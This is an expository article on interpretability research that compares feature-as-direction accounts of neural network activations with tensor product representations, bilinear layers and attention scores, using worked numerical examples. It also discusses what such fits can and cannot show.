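# Matrix-Valued and Bilinear Representations in Neural Networks

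## Features as directions, and what matrices and bilinear forms add

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step into an output. Interpretability research tries to work out what the intermediate numbers represent. Most of its methods treat each concept as a direction, a fixed pattern that the network adds to its intermediate numbers when the concept is present. This approach describes which concepts are present but not how they are related. Several research groups have therefore used outer products, matrices, and functions that multiply one feature by another to represent pairs of features.

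### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, often several thousand numbers long. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, with each layer adding its output to the vectors it receives. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an *activation*.

Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, alternate two kinds of layer. One kind, the attention layer, moves information between positions. It multiplies each activation by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The layer turns these scores into weights that sum to one and outputs the weighted average of the values.

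A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. These layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026). In recent models the feed-forward layer is *gated*. It multiplies the activation by two different matrices, passes one of the results through a nonlinear function, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and maps the product back to the original size with a third matrix. So both kinds of layer multiply together quantities computed from activations.

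### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that features are directions is usually called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularized the wording that a representation is linear if its features correspond to directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers using the phrase by December 2025, 607 of them from 2023 or later. These papers use the phrase in different senses, three of which are common.

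In the additive form, an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and aᵢ is its strength. Elhage and colleagues claim linearity only for this step from features to activation; the features may be complicated functions of the text. They expect networks to favour this format partly because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored this way in a single step.

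Another form of the claim is that a linear *probe*, a small classifier that computes w·x + b, can read the concept from an activation x. In an example from *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), the log-odds that a model's output will be in French are a linear function of the activation. A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. In a model of the board game Othello, probes for black against white pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%.

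The remaining form is about editing. Adding a concept's vector to an activation, which researchers call *steering*, should change the model's behaviour accordingly. Strengthening one learned direction in Claude 3 Sonnet made it write more about the Golden Gate Bridge. The older evidence comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding one gender vector can change the gender of many words. This arithmetic works inconsistently. Lee and colleagues report that the GloVe embeddings scored 75% on one set of analogy tests and below 30% on a larger one.

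A probe and a steering vector are arrays of the same length, but they are different mathematical objects. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows this with a change of coordinates. If we double the scale of one coordinate of activation space, the matching entry of a steering vector must double to produce the same edit, while the matching entry of a probe must halve to give the same reading. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) formally connected the two for a model's last layer, but whether they are equivalent more generally is a separate mathematical question.

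Versions of the hypothesis also differ in scope. The strong version is that every feature a network uses has its own direction, and the weak version is that some features do. The weak version is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis.

### More directions than dimensions

A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. The proposed solution is *superposition*, in which a network stores features along *almost* perpendicular directions. The number of such directions grows exponentially with *n*, so the network can store many more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them.

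Elhage's group demonstrated this in a very small network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually active together, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so the dot product that reads one feature gives about 0.31 when only its neighbour is active, whereas perpendicular directions would give zero. The benefit of representing more features outweighs this interference because sparse features are seldom active together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that features that are dense, important or require low error tend to receive directions with less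 interference.

*Sparse autoencoders* are meant to undo the packing. Each one learns a large dictionary of directions, called *atoms*, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them, x ≈ z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …, where almost all of the strengths zᵢ are zero. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) defines the linear representation hypothesis as this sparse sum and treats it as a working assumption of the method, not an established fact. This caution is reasonable because a method that can only return directions will do so whatever the underlying structure is.

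### Cats chase dogs

A sum of vectors is the same in any order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a problem, using the sentence "cats chase dogs". Let cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1), and leave out the verb, which adds the same vector to both sentences below. "Cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1). Adding vectors for the grammatical roles does not help. With subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), both sentences come to (2, 2), because the sum does not show which word has which role. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*.

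Multiplication does tie them. The *outer product* of two vectors f and r, written f ⊗ r or frᵀ, is the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is fᵢ times rⱼ. Take one outer product for each word and its role, then add the matrices:

| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of words | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Subject word ⊗ subject | rows (1, 0), (0, 0) | rows (0, 0), (1, 0) |
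| Object word ⊗ object | rows (0, 0), (0, 1) | rows (0, 1), (0, 0) |
| Sum of the two matrices | rows (1, 0), (0, 1) | rows (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| That sum times subject (1, 0) | (1, 0), cats | (0, 1), dogs |
| That sum times object (0, 1) | (0, 1), dogs | (1, 0), cats |

The two sentences now have different matrices, and multiplying a matrix by a role vector returns the word in that role. This works because (frᵀ)r′ = f(r·r′), which keeps f when the roles match and cancels it when they are perpendicular.

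This scheme is the *tensor product representation*. Smolensky introduced it in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), partly in reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks could not represent structured thoughts. Smolensky calls the content elements *fillers* and the positions *roles*. Joining a filler to a role is *binding*, and recovering a filler from its role is *unbinding*. Smolensky proposed the scheme as a way to design networks. McCoy's group defends the newer hypothesis that ordinary networks learn the same structure through training.

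Role vectors in a trained network need not be perpendicular, and Smolensky worked out the consequences. If subject stays (1, 0) but object is (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the matrix for "cats chase dogs" by the subject vector gives (1, 0.6), which is cats plus an unwanted 0.6 of dogs. For roles of equal length, the size of this intrusion is the cosine of the angle between them. Multiplying the matrix by u = (1, −0.75) instead returns exactly (1, 0), because u has dot product 1 with subject and 0 with object. Such an unbinding vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

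The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that sum to it. A single binding has rank one, and both matrices in the example have rank two. Rank does not simply count words, though. "Dogs chase dogs" has two bindings, but they merge into dogs ⊗ (subject + object), which has rank one. (In Smolensky's paper "a tensor of rank two" means something else, an array with two indices.)

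### From a matrix back to a vector

An activation in a transformer is a vector, so a tensor product representation must be flattened into a vector before it can describe one. Flattening writes the matrix's rows one after another: "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). The flattened vector can be very long, which is why Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call the outer product "a cheat". Binding two vectors of 4,000 numbers takes 16 million entries. Either the fillers and roles must be short vectors or something must compress the result. McCoy and colleagues allow for compression with a learned linear map, so that the activation is W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b, where W stretches, rotates or shrinks the flattened matrix and b is a constant shift.

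Adding plain directions can still represent which word fills which role if every combination has its own direction, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". These are called *atomic pair features*. McCoy and colleagues object that this requires an enormous number of directions, since 10,000 words in 10 roles need 100,000 of them, while a tensor product representation builds them all from 10,010 vectors.

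The cats-and-dogs example cannot settle this dispute. Its filler and role vectors each have a single 1 and the rest zeros, so the four possible bindings flatten to four perpendicular unit vectors, which is what atomic pair features might look like. The two accounts differ when fillers share structure. Suppose kittens = (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.8 cats + 0.6 dogs. The outer product is *bilinear*, meaning linear in each of its two inputs while the other stays fixed. "Kittens as subject" must therefore equal 0.8 "cats as subject" plus 0.6 "dogs as subject", and the same weights must apply in the object role. Applying the map W preserves these relations. Atomic pair features could follow the same pattern, but there would be no reason to expect it. A good test is therefore whether vectors fitted to some combinations of word and role predict the held-out combinations.

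### Multiplying features

Products can be used for computation as well as binding. The clearest example is a gated feed-forward layer without its nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, call this a *bilinear layer* and report that it does almost as well in language modelling as the gated layers in common use. Each hidden unit takes the dot products of the activation x with two weight vectors, w and v, and multiplies them to get (w·x)(v·x). This equals xᵀ(wvᵀ)x, which is a *quadratic form*, a single number computed from a vector x and a matrix. Here the matrix is wvᵀ, the outer product of the two weight vectors.

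With w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the output is x₁x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are features that are each 0 or 1, the unit responds only when both are present. No weighted sum of the two can do this. Doubling x quadruples the output, and flipping the sign of x leaves it unchanged. Many matrices give the same quadratic form, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number. Pearce and colleagues therefore use the symmetric matrix, which here has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), and inspect its perpendicular eigenvectors.

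A layer has one such matrix for each output. Stacked, these matrices form a *third-order tensor*, a block of numbers with three indices, one for the output and two for the pair of inputs. Sharkey (2023) showed in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* that the entire layer can be expressed using linear operations on this tensor. This exact equivalence doesn't hold for an ordinary gated layer because of its nonlinear function.

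Attention uses a related product. A query is a learned matrix times the activation at one token position, and a key is another learned matrix times the activation at a second position. Their dot product, the raw attention score, has the form xᵀMy, where x and y are the two activations and M combines the two matrices. This score is bilinear in x and y, but the attention weights computed from the scores are not.

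### Three claims

Three different claims travel under phrases like "networks use matrices, not vectors", and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

*Matrix-valued storage* is the claim that the stored object has two indices and that the network uses it as a matrix, for example by multiplying it with a vector to retrieve something. A single transformer activation is a vector, so it does not seem to qualify. The memories of certain recurrent models are better candidates because they add an outer product for each new token.

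*Product structure inside a vector* is the claim that an activation, although a plain list of numbers, is a flattened and perhaps compressed sum of bindings. Linear probes and steering cannot settle whether this structure is present, because they can succeed with or without it. In the flattened example, replacing dogs with cats in the subject role adds (1, 0, −1, 0) whatever the object is, so a constant steering vector works. Unbinding is also linear, so a linear probe can perform it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses tensor product representations to derive additive analogies and probes. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Othello: the directions that probes find may be projections of a more structured object.

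*Bilinear computation* refers to an operation, not a representation format. A unit that outputs x₁x₂ multiplies two features, each of which may be an ordinary direction. A vector can also have product structure without the network having multiplied anything to create it. If a role is fixed in advance, the network can bind a filler, such as a word, to that role by applying a linear map to the filler. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme of this kind, which stores an ordered pair as Ax + By with one matrix for each position, and they note that it resembles the output of attention layers. The network needs to multiply when the filler and role both vary and it has to combine them while processing the input.

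Some findings cited against the linear picture fall under none of these headings. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle. This counts against the strong version of the hypothesis, because no single direction can represent a circle. But a day at angle θ contributes cos θ · p + sin θ · q for two fixed vectors p and q, and that contribution can still be added to everything else in the activation. Yao and colleagues class such features as linear, with a plane in place of a line. The network may use products when it calculates with the circle. Moving a day at angle θ forward by an angle φ means computing cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ. A network that used this formula to work out "three days after Tuesday" would be performing bilinear computation on features that it stores as ordinary vectors.

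## Mathematical arguments on matrices and long vectors

One mathematical objection applies to all three claims. A matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns is a list of *mn* numbers, so a network that stores a matrix also stores a long vector. Flattening the matrix into this vector doesn't change the results of addition, scaling or dot products. Bilinear computation also seems to reduce to operations on vectors. The quadratic form xᵀWx is the sum of Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of entries, which is the dot product of the flattened W with the flattened outer product x ⊗ x. A bilinear function of x is therefore a linear function of the products of x's entries. On this view, matrices are a notation for vectors, and the linear representation hypothesis already covers them.

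The algebra is correct, so the question is what the matrix claims still say once it is granted.

### What flattening loses

For bilinear computation, the objection relies on a vector of products that the network does not hold. The activation contains x₁ and x₂ but not x₁x₂, so some part of the network has to multiply them. By the same reasoning, every polynomial would be linear, because it is a weighted sum of powers of its variable. The vector would also be very long, with 8,390,656 distinct products for an activation with 4,096 entries. A linear probe with that many weights could fit almost any labelling of a million examples, so its success would show little.

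Flattening a matrix into a list for storage loses its rank. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) has rank one, and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank two. Flattened, they become (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), and an invertible change of coordinates turns the first list into the second. A list of four numbers has a rank only if we record where the rows end and forbid changes that mix the entries arbitrarily. The permitted changes to a matrix M are M → AMBᵀ, with A and B invertible, which never alter the rank. Calling the numbers a matrix is therefore a claim about which changes leave the object the same.

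Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, distinguished by which representations each claim treats as equivalent. A full statement of one claim has four parts: the group of changes that count as mere redescription, the mathematical object under study, the procedure that extracts this object from activations, and the property asserted of it. Applying a permitted change to the activations should change the extracted object in a corresponding way, without affecting whether the property holds.

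Yao and colleagues compare three groups of transformations. Affine transformations apply any invertible linear map and a shift, and preserve straight lines and the dimensions of subspaces. Similarities allow only rotation, reflection, shifting and uniform scaling, so they also preserve angles. Isometries preserve lengths as well. Yao and colleagues measure a claim's strength by the largest group under which it remains true. "These two concept directions are perpendicular" remains true under similarities but not under all affine transformations, so the claim depends on a choice of geometry for activation space.

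Sometimes the architecture determines which representation to use. Suppose an attention layer has the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Triple the first entry of every key and divide the first entry of every query by three. Each dot product of a query with a key, which is the bilinear score xᵀMy, stays the same, so the model computes exactly the same function. But the keys are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the cosine between them has risen from 0 to 0.8. The cosine therefore depends on the particular weights, even when the function is the same. Yao and colleagues show that a restricted version of this problem remains in models with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions. For attention scores, then, the objection is backwards, because the bilinear form has a fixed meaning and the separate query and key vectors are partly a matter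 of notation.

One could answer that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model people use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they would want to see the same geometry in other training runs before attributing it to more than that one run. The survey by Lee and colleagues reaches a compatible view without the group theory. It treats a claim about linear representations as well defined only once the researcher has specified the model, the location in it, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

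### A tensor product representation is a sum of directions

The long-vector objection does most damage to the claim about product structure inside an activation. In the formula W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b, the map W is linear, so it can move inside the sum:

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁) + W(f₂ ⊗ r₂) + … + b.

Each term is a fixed vector v(f, r) for one pair of filler f and role r. "Cats chase dogs", again without its verb, becomes v(cats, subject) + v(dogs, object) + b. This is the additive form of the linear representation hypothesis, with filler-role pairs as the features. The sum is also sparse, because a sentence uses only a few of the possible pairs.

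McCoy and colleagues use this sum in their own edits. To turn the representation of the list Q, M, Z into that of Q, M, U, they subtract the vector for "Z in third place" and add the vector for "U in third place". Zhang and McCoy derive a sparse autoencoder with one atom for each pair. Evidence that activations are sums of pair vectors therefore supports both accounts equally.

The extra claim is that the pair vectors factor into reusable fillers and roles, so the weights that built kittens from cats and dogs, 0.8 and 0.6, hold in every role. Suppose a researcher measures these pair vectors in the object role: cats (2, 1), dogs (0, 3) and kittens (1.6, 2.6). The weights reproduce the kittens vector. If cats is (1, 0) and dogs is (1, −2) in the subject role, then kittens must be (1.4, −1.2) there for the claim to hold. Testing the claim in this example requires the second role, because two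 independent vectors can be combined to produce any vector in the plane, so suitable weights always exist for a single role.

Affine changes do not change these weights, so by Yao and colleagues' standard a claim about them is stronger than one about angles. The same reasoning explains why McCoy and colleagues leave W free. They compare W to the constant that converts height in metres to height in feet, which changes the numbers but not the structure.

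### When the extra claim is empty

If the filler vectors are linearly independent and the role vectors are too, then all the outer products fᵢ ⊗ rⱼ are linearly independent. To see this, suppose that a weighted sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ ⊗ rⱼ equals zero. Multiplying it by the unbinding vector for role *k* removes the terms for every other role and leaves Σᵢ cᵢₖfᵢ = 0. Since the fillers are independent, every cᵢₖ is zero. This holds for every role *k*, so all the weights are zero.

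A linear map can send linearly independent vectors anywhere, so for *any* table of pair vectors, however irregular, there is a W that reproduces it exactly. In the simplest case, which McCoy and colleagues describe and the cats-and-dogs example uses, each outer product flattens to a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With two words and two roles, W has four columns, one for each pair. If these columns are (3, 1), (−2, 0), (0, 7) and (5, 5), then those are the four pair vectors. W is then just a lookup table, so the fact that the formula fits is not evidence of any structure based on fillers and roles.

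Real experiments can easily meet this condition. Zhang and McCoy used the formula to imitate activation patching, a test in which researchers copy an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another. Their sentences used 77 occupations and 5 verbs in three roles. The filler vectors had 128 entries and the role vectors had four, so the vectors for all 82 words could be independent, and so could those for all three roles. The imitation matched ordinary patching with correlations above 0.999 in three language models, but a table of unrelated vectors, one for each filler-role pair, could have matched it just as well.

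Using shorter vectors makes the claim restrictive again. For a fixed role, W(f ⊗ r) is linear in f, so it equals Aᵣf for some matrix Aᵣ that belongs to that role. Joining each word's pair vectors for all the roles end to end gives a table with one row per word. If filler vectors have *a* entries, each row is a linear function of *a* numbers, so the table has rank at most *a*. A table of unrelated vectors would usually have a much higher rank. McCoy and colleagues determine *a* during fitting by adding a penalty that pushes whole coordinates of the filler and role vectors to zero, so that the fit uses as few as possible. For three language models, fits without the penalty scored 0.00 on inputs made from withheld pairs, and fits with it scored 0.86 to 0.90.

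When there are few roles, the role half of the claim also barely constrains the matrices Aᵣ. Three role vectors with only three entries each can be linearly independent, and then the three matrices can be arbitrary. The formula reduces to A₁f₁ + A₂f₂ + A₃f₃, which is the matrix binding scheme that Wattenberg and Viégas describe. A successful fit can therefore show that the words are reusable across roles, but not that the roles have anything in common.

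Accuracy on the pairs used in the fit is therefore not evidence of factoring, but accuracy on unseen pairs can distinguish factoring from a lookup table. In the lookup-table solution, each pair has its own column of W. Training never adjusts the columns for unseen pairs, so the predictions for those pairs are arbitrary. When McCoy and colleagues built an encoder with a random vector for every pair, their method fitted the seen pairs well but failed completely on the unseen ones.

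Passing this test would not show which binding scheme the network uses, because other ways of binding two vectors are linear maps of the outer product. Circular convolution, for example, turns (f₁, f₂) and (r₁, r₂) into (f₁r₁ + f₂r₂, f₁r₂ + f₂r₁), whose entries are sums of entries of the outer product. McCoy and colleagues state that all the major schemes are special cases of their formula. A good fit also does not show that the network would handle a new pair correctly. Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, is a lookup table in which nothing forces related words to have related vectors. Training gave those vectors some regular structure anyway, but a word missing from the training data would have had no sensible vector.

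### One pair or several

A simpler, additive model also predicts unseen pairs. Suppose an activation represents a single word (the filler) in a single role, and the network adds their vectors: v(f, r) = f + r. If the filler vectors and the role vectors occupy separate subspaces, linear probes can read both. "Kittens as subject" needs no training example, because it is the kittens vector plus the subject vector. So when each activation holds one pair, success on unseen pairs does not show that the network multiplies the vectors. This applies to the part of McCoy and colleagues' evidence where they modelled each activation in their standard transformers, trained on lists of letters, as one letter in one position.

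The rival fails once one activation holds two pairs. Subtract the representation of "dogs chase cats" from that of "cats chase dogs", and the result is

v(cats, subject) + v(dogs, object) − v(dogs, subject) − v(cats, object).

If each pair vector is the sum of its filler and role vectors, the difference between the two sentences' representations is zero, just as both sentences came to (2, 2) earlier. With outer products, the difference is W applied to (cats − dogs) ⊗ (subject − object), which is nonzero unless W maps that product to zero. In the four-entry example from the previous section, the product is the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which is the difference between the two sentence matrices.

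Statisticians call this four-term expression an interaction because the effect of changing the word depends on the role. Any sum of pair vectors that distinguishes the two sentences must contain an interaction, but either a table of atomic pair features or a product can supply it. Word order therefore rules out plain addition without settling which of the two is used. Evidence for the product has to come from both activations that hold several pairs and pairs that the researcher withheld.

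### A million pair features

The other argument against atomic pair features is their number, especially with a realistic vocabulary. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, there are a million pair features. Representing fillers and roles separately takes 50,020 vectors and one map, W. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, the full table of pair features has about 4.1 billion entries. With filler vectors of length 200 and role vectors of length 20, the separate vectors and W have about 26 million entries in total, of which 16.4 million are in W.

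These figures measure the length of a description. They would be direct evidence against the table if an activation could not hold a million features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) works out how many it can hold. The paper distinguishes *linear representation*, the additive form of the hypothesis, from *linear accessibility*, which means that a fixed linear probe can recover each feature's value to within a small error. Earlier work often merged the two.

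Suppose there are *m* features, of which at most *k* are active at once. Older results in compressed sensing show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if any decoding algorithm is allowed. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that k² log m dimensions are enough, up to a constant that depends on the permitted error, and that k² log(m/k) / log k are necessary. A sum of directions can therefore hold features that linear probes cannot read accurately, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence against the additive hypothesis and for matrix representations.

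The k² arises because a probe for one feature also responds slightly to every other active feature, and in the worst case all *k* responses have the same sign and add up. To keep the total error below ε, each response must be smaller than ε/k. Random vectors in *d* dimensions have dot products of about 1/√d, so *d* has to grow with k²/ε². For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues consider the table of every probe's response to every feature. This table must be close enough to the identity matrix to have high rank, and its rank cannot exceed *d*, so *d* must be large. Adding a bias and an activation function to each probe does not improve the bound.

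In both results *m* appears only inside a logarithm, so extra features require few extra dimensions. Moving from 50,000 word features to a million pair features, with the same number active, raises log *m* by 28%. However, the random construction in the proof needs about 88,000 dimensions to keep errors below one half for *every* possible set of 20 active features. A typical set needs far fewer. With random vectors of 4,096 entries and 20 active features of equal strength, the error in one reading is usually about 0.07, and the largest among a million readings is around 0.35, which is still small enough to tell an active feature from an inactive one.

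So storage does not rule out a million atomic pair features. The better argument for factoring is that it makes the features easier for later layers to use. Garg and colleagues point out that a following layer with *n* neurons contains only *n* linear probes, so it cannot read a million features one at a time. If the pair vectors are factored, a single unbinding map can return the subject's filler vector for any word, and the next layer can process that word as it would anywhere else. If the pair vectors are unrelated, in general no linear map can do this exactly for more words than the activation has dimensions. Factoring is therefore useful to a network, which is a reason to look for it but not evidence that training produces it.

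### Duplicate entries in a feature dictionary

If networks do combine features in these ways, a sparse autoencoder could return a misleading dictionary. Wattenberg and Viégas consider z = x + Ay, where x and y are sparse sums of the same *m* feature vectors vᵢ and A is a random matrix. Because Avᵢ is nearly perpendicular to vᵢ, z looks like a sparse sum of 2*m* unrelated features, and a good dictionary-learning method will probably return all of them. Each concept then has two atoms, one for each position in the pair. They call these duplicates *echo features*. A list of three gives three copies of each concept. Outer products are worse because *m* features can form *m*² pairs, so a thousand concepts would give a million potential atoms.

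Many of those atoms would be too rare to learn. A dataset may contain enough examples to learn one feature for "inspiring" and another for "architecture" but too few to learn one for "inspiring architecture", so the dictionary would omit the combination. Wattenberg and Viégas call what such methods miss "dark matter". Their evidence from a real model is only suggestive. A dictionary that Trenton Bricken and colleagues published in 2023 has one feature for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single feature for English prepositions. A product of "preposition" and "topic" would create this pattern, but so might an uneven clustering of ordinary features.

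Echo features could also make steering go wrong. Imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one, so that tᵢ becomes tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁, and let v be the direction for toxic content. After this layer, toxicity in the current token appears along v and toxicity in the previous token along Av. A researcher who trains a probe only on the last token of each prompt, usually a harmless function word, may get Av. The probe predicts toxicity well, but subtracting Av removes only the information about the preceding word. If the model relies more on the current word, the best edit is some mixture c₁v + c₂Av with unequal weights, which the probe does not reveal. Several studies had already found that the best vector for predicting a behaviour differs from the best one for changing it, and Wattenberg and Viégas offer echo features as a possible cause. (Ordinary correlations in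 the data are another.)

They describe these arguments as conjectural, and the idealization matters because the output matrices of individual attention heads have low rank, so they erase many features instead of echoing them. Nothing guarantees that such a matrix is far from the identity, either. But the proposal is testable. If one matrix maps a large number of atoms onto their supposed duplicates, the duplicates are echoes, and knowing the matrix would shorten the catalogue. The fit could again be empty, since an unconstrained matrix can map as many independent atoms as the activation has dimensions onto any targets, so the matrix has to be fitted on some duplicates and then predict the others.

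### Features as cases

Defenders of the additive view can also reply that a feature need not be a unit of the network's own algorithm. Finding the true units is difficult even in tiny networks. For example, researchers first described one layer of a well-studied network trained on modular addition as multiplying sines and cosines, but later work found that the layer approximates an integral that gives the same answer.

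A feature can instead define a class of inputs on which the model behaves similarly. "Cats as subject", "cats as object", "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object" are then four cases, like the classes of input that a programmer tests separately. If the model behaves uniformly within each case, checking all four is enough, whether the network looks up four vectors or builds them from two words and two roles. For facts that a network has memorized, such as birthdays, there may be no structure to find beyond the individual cases.

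This reply is fair, so the additive hypothesis and the factoring claim can both be true of the same activation. But we can't use a list of cases to predict a case that is not on it. An auditor who has checked how a model treats 900,000 of the million pairs has learned nothing about the other 100,000 unless the pair vectors and the model's use of them follow a common rule.

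## Evidence from the weights of bilinear layers and attention

A network applies the same weights to every input, so a rule read from the weights also applies to untested inputs. Such rules are hard to extract from most feed-forward layers, but the weights of a bilinear layer translate exactly into rules about pairs of input values.

### From two weight matrices to a tensor

A bilinear layer computes (W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x), where ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Entry *i* of W₁x is the sum of W₁[i,j]xⱼ over all *j*, and entry *i* of W₂x is the sum of W₂[i,k]xₖ over all *k*. Multiplying out the two sums gives hidden unit *i*:

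hᵢ = Σⱼₖ W₁[i,j] W₂[i,k] xⱼxₖ.

A bilinear layer's output depends on the input only through the products xⱼxₖ. The coefficients of these products are fixed once training ends, and they form a third-order tensor with entries Tᵢⱼₖ = W₁[i,j] W₂[i,k]. Sharkey derived this in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, which started this line of work.

Sharkey also used the formula to show that if the input is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are feature directions, the output is a sum of four terms: d₁ with itself, d₂ with itself, d₁ with d₂, and d₂ with d₁. With more active features there are more terms, but each still involves at most two features. An ordinary layer doesn't have this limit. For example, suppose three features *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, and a neuron uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron ReLU(a + b + c − 2) is nonzero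 only when all three features are 1, and no sum of functions that each depend on only two of the features can do this.

More speculatively, Sharkey argued in the note that if a network can represent exponentially many features, nobody can list them all, but it may be possible to understand a smaller set of primitive features and the rules that combine them. He left this to later experiments.

### From an output to input patterns

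A feed-forward layer also has an output matrix, which combines the hidden units. For a given output direction, such as the one that raises a classifier's score for the digit 5, let cᵢ be the weight on hidden unit *i*. The output in that direction is Σᵢ cᵢ(wᵢ·x)(vᵢ·x), where wᵢ and vᵢ are row *i* of W₁ and W₂. This equals xᵀQx, with Q = Σᵢ cᵢwᵢvᵢᵀ.

As before, averaging Q with its transpose makes it symmetric without changing the output. It then has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … of length one, with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and the output becomes

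xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + ….

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input. Its squared dot product with the input measures how strongly the input matches the pattern, and its eigenvalue determines how much a match raises or lowers the output.

For the product x₁x₂, Q has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Its eigenvalues are ½, with an eigenvector along (1, 1), and −½, with an eigenvector along (1, −1). After scaling both eigenvectors to length one, the two terms are ¼(x₁ + x₂)² and −¼(x₁ − x₂)²:

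| Input | Term for (1, 1) | Term for (1, −1) | Output x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When only one feature is present, it matches both patterns equally and the terms cancel.

Different sets of hidden units can compute the same function. For example, one unit could multiply x₁ by x₂ directly, or two units could compute (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², with output weights of ¼ and −¼. Both versions have the same symmetric matrix Q. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use the more general fact that two networks built from such products compute the same function exactly when their symmetrized tensors are equal. By Yao and colleagues' standard, Q is therefore a better object to interpret than the individual neurons.

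The eigenvectors are less reliable because they depend on the choice of coordinates. The product x₁x₂ also equals ⅛(2x₁ + x₂)² − ⅛(2x₁ − x₂)², and these are the patterns we would get if we doubled the scale of x₁. An invertible linear change of coordinates preserves only the number of positive and negative eigenvalues, and hence the rank. Pixels are natural coordinates for images, but there is no equally obvious choice for the hidden activations of a language model.

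Low rank in an output direction's matrix is still informative because it results from training, not from the architecture. The matrix for a single hidden unit has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, but the matrix for an output direction that draws on thousands of units can have as many large eigenvalues as the input has dimensions.

### Image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues applied this method to small classifiers for MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Each classifier had an embedding matrix, one bilinear layer and an output matrix. The researchers computed the eigenvectors for each class and projected them back onto the pixels, without running the model on any images.

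For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. The two leading positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal top stroke in two different positions, and the next two matched the bottom segment. The negative eigenvectors generally matched evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. In the clothing model, the leading eigenvectors responded to edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

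The training method affected how readable the patterns were. Without regularization, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the image border, a sign of overfitting. Adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

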